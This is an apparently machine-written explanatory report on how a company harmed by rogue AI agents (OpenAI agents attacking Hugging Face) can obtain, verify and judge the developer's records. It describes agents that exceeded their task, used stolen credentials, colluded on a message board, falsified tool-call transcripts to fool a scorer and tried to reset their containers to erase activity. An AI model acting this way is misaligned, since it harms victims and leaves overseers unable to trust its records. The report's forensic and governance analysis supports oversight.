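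The logging rules in the EU's AI Act would not have helped Hugging Face much. The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge creditworthiness, to record events automatically. The provider and the business using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Lawmakers set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A harmed party should check which date is in force before citing the rule.

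An internal hacking test isn't on the high-risk list, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The travel agency's assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk either, so the clinic would depend on the agency's contract and the developer's ordinary retention period.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which companies would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse the root cause. When they wrote, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or which records to use. The reports go to the authorities, so the harmed party still has to request the records itself.

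### The request Hugging Face could have sent

Hugging Face first knew whom to ask on 20 July. By then it had closed the routes it had found and replaced many credentials, so its request could have been quite specific. The table lists what it might have asked for, most urgent first, and what had happened to each item by early December 2026.

| Request | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records, including the package server's old storage | Not known to have been provided | OpenAI reports preserving the storage, but has published no promise about how long it will keep the records |
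| Confirm that every agent with our credentials has stopped, and when | Later published | OpenAI dates the shutdowns from 19 to 29 July |
| Hashes of every credential of ours that the agents held | Not known to have been provided | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about those it found in one storage account |
| Every outside place with copies of our data or credentials | Not known to have been provided | Hugging Face did not know about one large list of links in September |
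| Accounts, connections and containers the agents created | Later published | In outline, without the exact names |
| Each successful action on our systems, in UTC | Later published | A table of key events only |
| The requests that exploited our flaws | Later published | The methods, without the full requests |
| Our customers' data and keys that the agents read | Later published | Descriptions of some files, without the owners' names |
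| Message board posts about us | Shown only to others | METR and Redwood Research received the main board, and METR quotes a small selection |
| Transcripts of runs that touched our systems | Shown only to others | METR and Redwood Research read them, and the public got short extracts |
| The agents' exact instructions | Shown only to others | METR describes the task rules, but OpenAI left the prompt out of its report |
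| The models involved and what has changed since | Later published | OpenAI named one model and described the other |

"Not known to have been provided" means no public account mentions it. The two companies worked together on the forensic investigation, and Hugging Face may have received several of these items privately. The list of links is the clearest sign that Hugging Face didn't get everything, although it already had the attack code in those links.

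Most of the items marked "later published" came out on 26 August. By then Hugging Face could no longer use the shutdown dates to decide whether to keep its defences on alert. The table of events would still have helped it find gaps in its own reconstruction. For example, OpenAI describes a separate technique that made a Hugging Face server return a small piece of its memory. Hugging Face had mentioned two other ways in when it first disclosed the incident. If Hugging Face hadn't already found the memory leak, it needed to hear about it in July.

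METR and Redwood Research began reading the transcripts on 29 July, so OpenAI was able to show them to outsiders within nine days. Hugging Face had a stronger practical need than either group for the parts about its own systems. It could have asked for the passages in which agents decided to attack it, used its credentials or discussed what to do after losing access, rather than all 1,300 files.

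Hugging Face would also have had to say how OpenAI should find those passages. METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the known intrusion steps. A search like that finds mostly what the searchers already know about. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the main message board. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not, as it had thought, a stage of the plan. A request from Hugging Face should have covered every run that used the board or contacted a Hugging Face address, as well as the exact search OpenAI ran to find them.

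## Checking that the records are complete and true

A developer can agree to such a request and send everything its search found, but the records may still mislead the harmed party because some runs are missing or some records are false. METR and Redwood Research had to deal with both problems in August, and METR's report describes its methods in enough detail for others to copy.

Even counting the messages and files took some work. Most of the 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that the agents had split to fit on the board, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. Together, the files, the ordinary messages and a few thousand entries that were hard to classify make up the published figure of over 70,000 messages and files. A second count, based on the transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages. METR thinks that figure is too high, mainly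 because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

### Gaps that nobody intended

The keyword search that produced METR's first 285 or so transcripts was a sensible way to start, but it would miss an agent that helped the others without using any of the keywords.

To find out how much was missing from its transcripts, METR drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could find the transcript of the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the true share in the transcripts was roughly 30%. The transcripts lacked most of the attack even though the people who assembled them were trying to help.

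METR learned that agents had falsified tool calls only after OpenAI supplied the larger set, which covered ExploitGym runs by the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board. If METR had published after its second visit, its report would have left out the falsified tool calls.

Some activity was missing from the larger set too. When an agent's container reset, its memory and transcript reverted to an earlier state, but any messages it had posted since then stayed on the board. In its reasoning, one agent puzzled over messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. METR first calculated 7.5%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering the figure, so readers can't check that step. An unknown share of the transcripts also stop early.

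Cleaning up after an attack can also remove records, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. METR's copy of the main board dates from the same day. In a case like this, the victim should ask whether responders made the copy before or after the cleanup began.

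A business that runs somebody else's model may never have recorded the details. OpenClaw is a program that runs AI agents. Its documentation page *Privacy and trace context* says that the program's exported monitoring data leaves out prompts, responses, and tool inputs and outputs by default. This protects users' privacy. But if the travel agency had relied on data like this and given all of it to the veterinary clinic, the clinic would have learned that the agent used a tool at 14:06 without seeing the delete command.

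### Missing times

METR estimated when each action in the transcripts took place by looking for moments when an agent had received the real time, for example from its computer or in a website's reply. METR then assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

To test this, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 300 were further off, the worst by about nine hours. The test was easier than the real task, because METR could test only known times, which tend to have other known times close by.

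The 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved were a more independent check. METR's figures were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and its estimates for the ten actions in between were right to within a few minutes.

This is accurate enough to put the main events of a two-day attack in order, but not to match one command to one of several logins in the same minute. For the few events that matter most, the victim should ask for exact times from network logs.

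### Estimating what is missing from a sample

METR tested the larger set the same way as the first. It drew 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each one was written.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that had posted the message or written the automatic script that posted it, but not the exact action. One message remained unexplained. METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, probably because it counted one message twice. In three cases, the transcript ended between 30 minutes and three and a half hours before the agent posted the message, and in two, a reset had wiped the relevant part.

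METR concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent's transcript could be missing part of what the agent did.

A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error. One common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, which works better than a simple plus-or-minus figure when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

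(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.93 and n = 100, this comes to (0.949 ± 0.054) ÷ 1.038, or about 86% to 97%. The table gives the results for all four tests.

| Test | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First set, METR's messages about the attack | 3 of 15 | 7–45% |
| First set, OpenAI's messages about the attack | About 75 of 300 | 20–30% |
| Larger set, action found | 93 of 100 | 86–97% |
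| Larger set, agent found | 99 of 100 | 94.6–99.8% |

Three out of 15 was enough to show that the first set was badly incomplete, but not to estimate how incomplete it was. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate for the larger set, although the true figure could be slightly below 95% because of sampling error alone. With 1,000 messages and the same 93% share, the interval for actions would have narrowed to 91–94%.

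The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and this sample has other weaknesses. It measures the share of messages, so an agent that posted often counts far more than one that posted once. Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its package server, and METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

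For a victim, the test's most important weakness is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. If OpenAI had left the same events out of both, the test would not have detected the omission. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. Hugging Face could have run a stronger test using its own logs, which OpenAI did not control.

### Records the agents falsified

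METR found false transcripts as well as incomplete ones. Agents tampered with the system that carries out their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another, or show output that the command never produced. In one test, an agent entered a command to print "REAL" and then pause. The transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead, and the pause never happened.

Agents shared the technique on the message board. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 had used an early version that could only add false text in front of the real output. On 11 July they learned to hide the real output and then to replace the command altogether. METR counted at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, a little over 7% of its set. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% under looser definitions. When agents gave a reason for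 tampering, it was always to fool the automatic scorer. METR found no case of an agent tampering to fool a human investigator.

These were all small and obvious tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but such tests are also the easiest to find. METR replies that agents would probably have worked their way up to a convincing forgery, and it saw no medium-sized cases. The technique also left traces, since an agent had to set it up with commands that appear in the transcript. After that point, though, a reader could no longer be sure what the agent was doing.

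Changing a transcript afterwards was harder. Agents often edited the log files in their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so those edits did not affect them. Some agents tried to trigger a container reset, which would have erased their recent activity. METR saw no attempt succeed, but a successful reset would have erased the evidence that it happened, so METR relies partly on the many failed attempts that agents reported to one another on the board.

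The board is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The name on a message did not prove who had written it. On 13 July, 19 agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, but they signed only 429 that day, well under 1% of the total. To confirm who wrote the rest, METR had to find each message in its author's transcript. Agents also tried to delete and edit messages, but METR saw none succeed. By 19 July, however, agents had administrator access to the machines running the board, and METR's copy dates from the next day. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but it cannot rule this out because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

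METR also cannot rule out subtler falsification, successful editing after 13 July, or a small contribution by models other than the two it studied. These possibilities cast little doubt on its main findings, which draw on hundreds of transcripts. A victim whose conclusion depends on a single record has more reason to worry, for example if it relies on one transcript in which an agent appears never to have opened the customer database.

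### Having AI read the records

METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, mostly passages the analysis agents had picked out.

The analysis agents missed some things and invented others. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were genuine. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search designed to find them still missed those made by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main board.

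METR also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to it. Agents running on this model had cooperated with others in activity they knew to be out of scope, and METR worried that reading long records of collusion might encourage the model to collude again. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its models' reasoning to a competitor. A victim that analyses its own logs can choose a model more freely, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

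Few victims could afford an analysis on this scale. The $400,000 worth of free model time comes to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, including the repeated searches. At that rate the clinic could afford to have its single run analysed, but Hugging Face would have paid over $200,000 for the 700 agents that attacked it. OpenAI also raised METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the analysis at first.

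A victim can save money by first searching the records for its own addresses and credentials, then having an AI read only the surrounding passages. The victim should test the AI on events it already knows happened. If its own logs show 20 successful logins and the AI finds 14 of them in the transcripts, either the transcripts have gaps or the AI is missing things, and someone should search the transcripts for the other six by hand. A person should also read the original passage behind any finding that would change a decision.

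### Traces outside the developer's control

Some of the agents' activity left public traces, which outsiders could check without asking OpenAI. Swarm traces started from a public scan of about a dozen of the agents' shortened links. One chain of links held a program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another mentioned OpenAI's internal package server. The researchers then scanned millions of links from the same service, almost a million of which belonged to the agents.

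Swarm traces overstates what was new when it says that none of these details had been public before. In August, OpenAI had already described how agents chained a web testing service to a screenshot service to run code and read the results from an image. It had also disclosed that they got into Hugging Face's messaging platform. But its description of this relay is only a summary and doesn't mention link shorteners. The outside researchers published the agents' actual programs, so others can check what the agents were trying to do.

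Hugging Face recognised the programs, which is the best evidence that they are genuine. That recognition also means the collection doesn't show that the attack was bigger than Hugging Face thought. The number of decoded programs, over 80,000, isn't comparable with the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, because an agent can prepare a program without ever running it successfully.

The collection is also limited mainly to one channel, and the researchers describe it as preliminary. They removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems, and held back everything they had not decoded. They also withheld the names of the link services for safety, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

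Code is also poor evidence of motive. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work, whereas METR found that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Both can be true, because an agent may delete files to hide its work or just to tidy up. Somebody with access to both the code and the transcripts could look up the agent's reasoning at the time. OpenAI could also test its records by drawing 100 of the public programs at random and trying to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one.

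CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story of 16 September, reports that other researchers found agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for vulnerabilities in May, nearly two months before the break-in. According to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), the agents used two accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers.

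OpenAI's August report already covered part of this, describing agents that used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. The two hijacked accounts may well belong to owners of those tokens. The malformed files are the important new detail. OpenAI's account of May reads as if agents borrowed somebody's login to find a file or reach the internet, while the researchers describe agents testing the site for weaknesses. The July break-in also started with specially made files, but similar methods don't prove a connection, and OpenAI reports no evidence of one. A file can also be malformed by accident. Hugging Face could check its records of uploads from the two accounts, if it still has them.

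Public traces show what agents did, but their instructions are in the developer's records. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who say that agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys (the passwords that programs use). OpenAI answered that the tasks were benign. This doesn't contradict the researchers, since an agent with a harmless task can still attack somebody to complete it.

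The German wiki left a better public record. TechSpot reports that researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts and published a dataset of 14,666 edits made under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. The dataset begins 13 days before the first lists of links in Willison's timeline. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, because an agent can change its name and two agents can choose the same name.

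Once these names were public, others could search for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He found more sites within hours, and his group has traced likely activity to at least 14. Almost any victim could afford this method. It will miss agents that wrote differently, and a prankster can now copy the names, so posts from before the data came out are stronger evidence than later ones.

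### A checklist for the harmed party

- Ask for a written statement of how the developer selected the records. It should give the exact search terms, the dates, the models and kinds of run it covered, and the number of matches it left out. The larger set in August covered one test, two models and one week, and anyone who knows this also knows where else to look.
- Ask for a list of known gaps, including resets, transcripts that stop early and missing times. A developer that reports no gaps in a large set of records has probably not looked for them.
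- Have both sides compute a hash of every file when they collect it. If anybody later changes a single character, the hash will no longer match. A matching hash doesn't prove that the contents were true to begin with, and a transcript with a falsified command will pass this test.
- Keep the originals in write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete a file for a set period, even with an administrator's password. The developer should record transcripts outside the agent's workspace and copy them there as the agent works. The victim should store its own logs in the same way, because the developer may question those too.
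- Match the developer's records against the victim's own, in both directions. Hugging Face has already done this with the launchpad's logs, and it could do the same with OpenAI's transcripts. It could pick 100 of its 17,600 recovered actions at random and ask OpenAI to find each one. Even if OpenAI found all 100, the Wilson interval would run from 96% to 100%, so as many as 650 actions could still be missing. Hugging Face could then pick commands from the transcripts and look for them in its own logs. An agent that falsifies its transcript can hide a login from the developer, but the victim's server may still have recorded it.

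## What a developer withholds about an unreleased model

Even complete and accurate records cover only what a model did in particular runs. To judge what it might do next, a harmed party also needs to know how capable the model is, how the developer trained it, and which other models share that training. Some of this information is public once a model is released, but before then nearly all of it has to come from the developer.

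### What outsiders can learn

One released and one unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 26 June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model. METR has no such entry for the unreleased one, an internal research model, and could not query it while investigating the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either.

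*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders know so much less about unreleased models than released ones. Once a model is released, information about it comes out whether or not the developer likes it, because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write articles and competitors look for weaknesses. When only staff can use a model, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

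| Source of information | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer usually publishes one | Usually none |
| Access | Anyone can try the product | Selected staff only |
| Usage policy | Public rules for customers | Internal rules that outsiders rarely see |
| Outside tests | Possible without the developer's help | By invitation only |
| Problem reports | Users often post them publicly | Staff report them to the company |
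| Safeguards | Partly documented | Often weaker, and seldom documented |

Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. As METR understands it, the internal research model was neither one of these nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. This helps a victim by ruling out the simplest explanation for the attack, that OpenAI had deliberately made a model that would act harmfully.

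### What OpenAI said and left out

OpenAI changed its description of the internal research model over five weeks. On 21 July, it called the model a "pre-release model" that was even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated the phrase. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would soon release it to the public. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 26 August, OpenAI's blog post called it "Internal Model 1", while METR's report used another OpenAI term, "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. A national CERT comparing these accounts would have had to work out that all the labels referred to the same model.

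The August reports added that OpenAI had trained the model, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, to be persistent and work with other agents. The table shows what the public did and did not learn about each part of the case.

| Item | Published | Withheld | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The main aims, and examples of rewarded cheating | Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the model | Intellectual property |
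| Instructions | Agents could use only a specified flaw to solve each task | The exact prompt | None |
| Reasoning | Up to thirty raw snippets in METR's report and about fifteen in OpenAI's blog post | Nearly all the rest of some 1,300 transcripts | Intellectual property |
| Quantities | "Tens of thousands" of agents, many running for days | The agents' budgets and other exact figures | Intellectual property |
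| Agent names | Most of the names METR mentions | Parts of some names | Intellectual property |
| Other services | Modal | Three more services on which agents used somebody's account | None |
| Unreleased model of 19 July | It belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra | Its name, its purpose and its transcripts | None |

Surprisingly, OpenAI did not disclose the exact prompt. Forlini points out that ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use as they are or adapt. If OpenAI used them unchanged, it could have said so without revealing anything. If it changed them, the changes might help explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this.

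The three unnamed services are among four that OpenAI's update of 28 July linked to the attack, with one account on each. Agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. The August technical report describes the relay, on Modal, and the storage account, on "Organization 1", but not the other two accounts. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the service owners directly, so they may know more than the public does.

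METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw snippets of reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked where it was unsure what an agent had meant. The paraphrases lose some of the tone, and an agent's outburst sometimes appears only as "[Excitement]". METR also had to replace part of one agent's name with "[big]", apparently because it included the size of the agent's budget.

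METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. If it had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the gap, METR would have qualified the statement. The statement is useful because readers would have noticed that qualification.

However, the statement covers only what was important to METR's conclusions on seven agreed questions. Those questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training. METR also did not investigate whether the internal research model had influenced OpenAI's commercial models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. The statement therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI withheld information a victim needs.

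### Do the reasons hold up?

A developer can have a good reason to withhold something from the public but not from the company its agents attacked. The table assumes the harmed party has signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Reason | Withhold from the public? | From the harmed party? | From a national CERT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes, for training methods and exact budgets | Only the details it has no use for | Yes, as it rarely needs them |
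| Copying through reasoning text | Yes, for full transcripts | No, if it reads them on the developer's premises | No, on the same terms |
| Exploitable flaws | Until there is a patch | Only unpatched flaws in other companies' products | No |
| Other people's data | Yes | Yes, apart from its own | Only the contents, as it may need victims' names |
| Legal exposure | Opinions and legal advice, but not basic facts | The same | The same |
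| Unfinished investigation | For some weeks | No, if the developer marks findings as provisional | No, on the same condition |

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern. A competitor that knew how long OpenAI let its agents work, or which tasks it trained them on, could skip expensive experiments. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that even a model's family can be sensitive, since it may reveal a new training run well before release. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Telling the veterinary clinic would not put training secrets at risk, but Hugging Face is a harder case because it works closely with companies that compete with OpenAI. An agreement could limit the information to its security staff or to an outside expert.

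OpenAI gave only "IP" as its reason for limiting the snippets, but it was probably worried about copying through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's output. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached an answer. The risk of distillation is a strong reason not to publish 1,300 full transcripts, but a weak reason to allow thirty short snippets and not 100, since nobody could copy a model from either. METR's staff read the raw text at OpenAI's offices, and Hugging Face's staff could have done the same with the parts about their company.

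A flaw stops being a good reason for secrecy once users have had time to install a patch. In August, OpenAI described the Artifactory flaws in some detail. It may have better grounds for secrecy about its monitoring systems, because a description could help an attacker or a later model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish such safeguards from the methods a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour. Describing those methods usually doesn't reveal a specific weakness, so security doesn't justify saying nothing about training.

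Protecting other people's data is the best reason not to publish everything. The transcripts contain live credentials, private files and the names of people whose accounts the agents used. Hugging Face shouldn't receive another victim's passwords either, but the developer can remove these details and hand over the rest. Withholding the name of a service is harder to defend, because it protects the service from bad publicity but leaves its other customers unwarned.

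Legal exposure probably affects what developers say more than they admit. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found OpenAI's first explanation poor and joked that if he had committed felony hacking, his lawyers would have written the press release, not his marketing team (The National, 2026). OpenAI had not yet answered the newspaper's questions about whether it had told federal authorities. It later wrote in its technical report that it had hired CrowdStrike and other experts "to assist counsel", which may let it claim legal privilege over some of their work. Such caution is understandable when prosecutors may be reading, but it protects the developer and hurts the victim, who still needs to know which model was involved and whether it is running. The two sides can agree in writing that sharing these facts is not an admission of fault.

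OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for withholding information in July because its investigation was unfinished. The early statements contained mistakes, including the phrase "pre-release model", and further statements would probably have contained more. But OpenAI gave METR access while the investigation was still going on, and it could have given Hugging Face provisional answers on the same terms. The excuse had mostly stopped applying by 26 August, when OpenAI published its findings.

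These reasons justify keeping most of the transcripts and the training details from the public, but they do not justify refusing to tell Hugging Face, in confidence, how the models that attacked it were related to the ones OpenAI was about to release.

### Calls for release and the developer's side

Several researchers asked OpenAI for more details in July. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for "far more details" so that others can learn from the case. She also wants AI companies in general to reveal more about how they use their own models internally (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether the agent in charge had been aware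 of the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour to itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

Five days after the article appeared, Greenblatt was at OpenAI's offices with two METR staff, reading transcripts to look for the answers himself. Their report also answers much of what Schulman asked. Several coordinators handed out work, with no single agent in charge. Agents that joined the attack often recognised that it was outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Schulman works for a competitor, so OpenAI's trade-secret argument applies directly to giving him the raw transcripts. Letting independent researchers read them and publish their findings was a sensible compromise for the public, but everyone else can't check most of the passages behind the conclusions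 and has to trust three people who relied heavily on AI summaries.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for publicly naming its own models as the cause a day after making the connection, before any outsider had done so. It invited METR back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment beyond the free model time.

A developer that gets only criticism for inviting investigators may keep quiet next time. METR says in a footnote to its report that it knew its work might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a less diplomatic investigator would probably have written a harsher report.

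The evidence on whether criticism discourages disclosure is limited and mixed. Anthropic published its own incidents within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, when OpenAI was already facing criticism, whereas Google waited until a newspaper asked. Neither company has said that the criticism of OpenAI affected its decision.

This argument is about the public. Researchers who want to study an attack are asking for a favour, and a developer may reasonably want something in return, such as control over trade secrets. Hugging Face did not volunteer to take part in OpenAI's test, so it should not have to ask for a favour to find out what attacked it.

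### The model of 19 July

An unreleased model broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI did not disclose until 26 August, 38 days later, that this was a different model from the internal research model in the Hugging Face attack. The model that broke in belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

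OpenAI had written on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. By its own account, this was accurate. The model that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July was closely related to OpenAI's next product, but it had not attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. A security team at Hugging Face could easily have taken the statement to mean that the next product had no connection with the affair. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public.

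Whether this should worry Hugging Face depends on where the behaviour came from.

| Possible source | What Hugging Face should expect | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training shared by the Astra family | Astra agents may try something similar | The model of 19 July belonged to this family |
| Post-training of particular research models | The risk fell when OpenAI shut those models down | Severe unauthorised communication rose during a training run that contributed to the internal research model |
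| The test and its surroundings | Any capable model in a similar test may do it | GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack, and the agents of 19 July reused what others had left behind |

All three may have contributed. The test probably mattered a lot, since at least three different models misbehaved in the same environment within two weeks. If so, that is fairly good news for Hugging Face, because OpenAI has since rebuilt that environment, and its products run with safeguards that the tests lacked. But this is only an inference from outside OpenAI. The company does not say how the model of 19 July was related to the internal research model, or whether Astra showed the same tendencies before release.

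Hugging Face could settle much of this with four questions:

- Which other models share the attacking model's base or post-training?
- Are any of them still running, and with what access to the internet?
- Has any later model learned from its output?
- Did OpenAI test later models for the same behaviour, and what did it find?

A developer could give useful information about an unreleased model on one page without revealing its training methods. Charnock and colleagues argue that knowing a model's family helps outsiders infer what safety training it probably had and trace behaviour across model generations.

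A developer may not know which of its models are still running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that everything using the family of internal research models was shut down. OpenAI then found another checkpoint from the family, a saved copy of a model from one stage of its training, and shut it down on 29 July. If Hugging Face had asked on 24 July whether any models from the family were still running, OpenAI could have mistakenly but honestly said no.

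### Proposals for governing internal models

Before the attack, researchers had pointed out the lack of information about internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them, rather than at release. This would give others more time to prepare.

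Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the laws and bills of 2025. The rules are often unclear on whether internal use counts, they assume that a model stays the same between assessments, and they give regulators no independent way to find out what models exist. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial plans before testing starts.

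Charnock and colleagues offer the most practical proposal. A developer would report on its internal models in four areas: capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For companies that find the full list too burdensome, the paper picks out four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
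- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards are in place;
- how much human experts review changes to the company's training systems.

The first of these might have helped in July, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board and had no clear rule about whom to tell. But the relationship between internal and public models is on the full list and not among the priorities, although it should be near the top for a harmed party.

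Definitions of an internally deployed model may also be too narrow for this case. Charnock and colleagues use the term for models that do important work inside the company, such as writing its code or generating training data. Kwon and Casper exclude systems still in development. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet in May during training, and they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The internal research model probably counts because some staff used it for research, but a model that had only been trained and tested might not. Rules meant to prevent a repeat of the July incident would have to cover training and testing as well as use. OpenAI's new rules do, and they require chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

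Reports could also come too late. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June, at most 72 days before the attack, so a quarterly report could have missed the internal research model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) missed OpenAI's internal research model. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, which shows that developers can share such models in confidence when they want to. But the assessment period ended on 16 March, and METR's next exercise began in August. By then OpenAI had trained the research model, tested it, lost control of it and locked it away.

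Regular reports would still give a victim somewhere to start, especially if they listed every model with access to tools and showed how the models were related. After an attack, the developer should have to update the list within days and send the victim the relevant part. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify such a report without access to the models.

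## Having an unreleased model examined

A harmed party can do most of its investigation with records alone. But some questions are about what the model would do in other circumstances, and answering those requires running the model or examining how the developer trained it.

### When the records are not enough

The July transcripts show agents with impossible tasks attacking Hugging Face, but not whether the same agents would have attacked if their tasks had been solvable or if they had never found the message board. To learn that, an investigator has to repeat the test and change one thing at a time.

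A victim may also want proof that a fix works, but a few clean runs prove very little. If a behaviour doesn't appear in n independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could be 1%, which would mean 200 attackers in a test with 20,000 agents. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even this estimate is too optimistic for a case like July's, because the formula assumes that runs don't affect one another, and these agents recruited each other.

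Running the model also helps a security team write better detection rules. Rules based on old logs will catch a repeat of the July attack, but by running the model on a decoy copy of its servers, the team can see what else the model tries. A similar public model may be good enough for this, since the team mostly wants to recognise agents in general.

The cause may also lie in training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on the board. If so, fixing the package server would not remove the tendency, and later models with the same training could have it too. METR's terms did not allow it to look into this.

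### Six levels of access

Developers can let outsiders examine a model to very different degrees. The table starts with what costs the developer least.

| Access | What it can establish | Weaknesses and risks |
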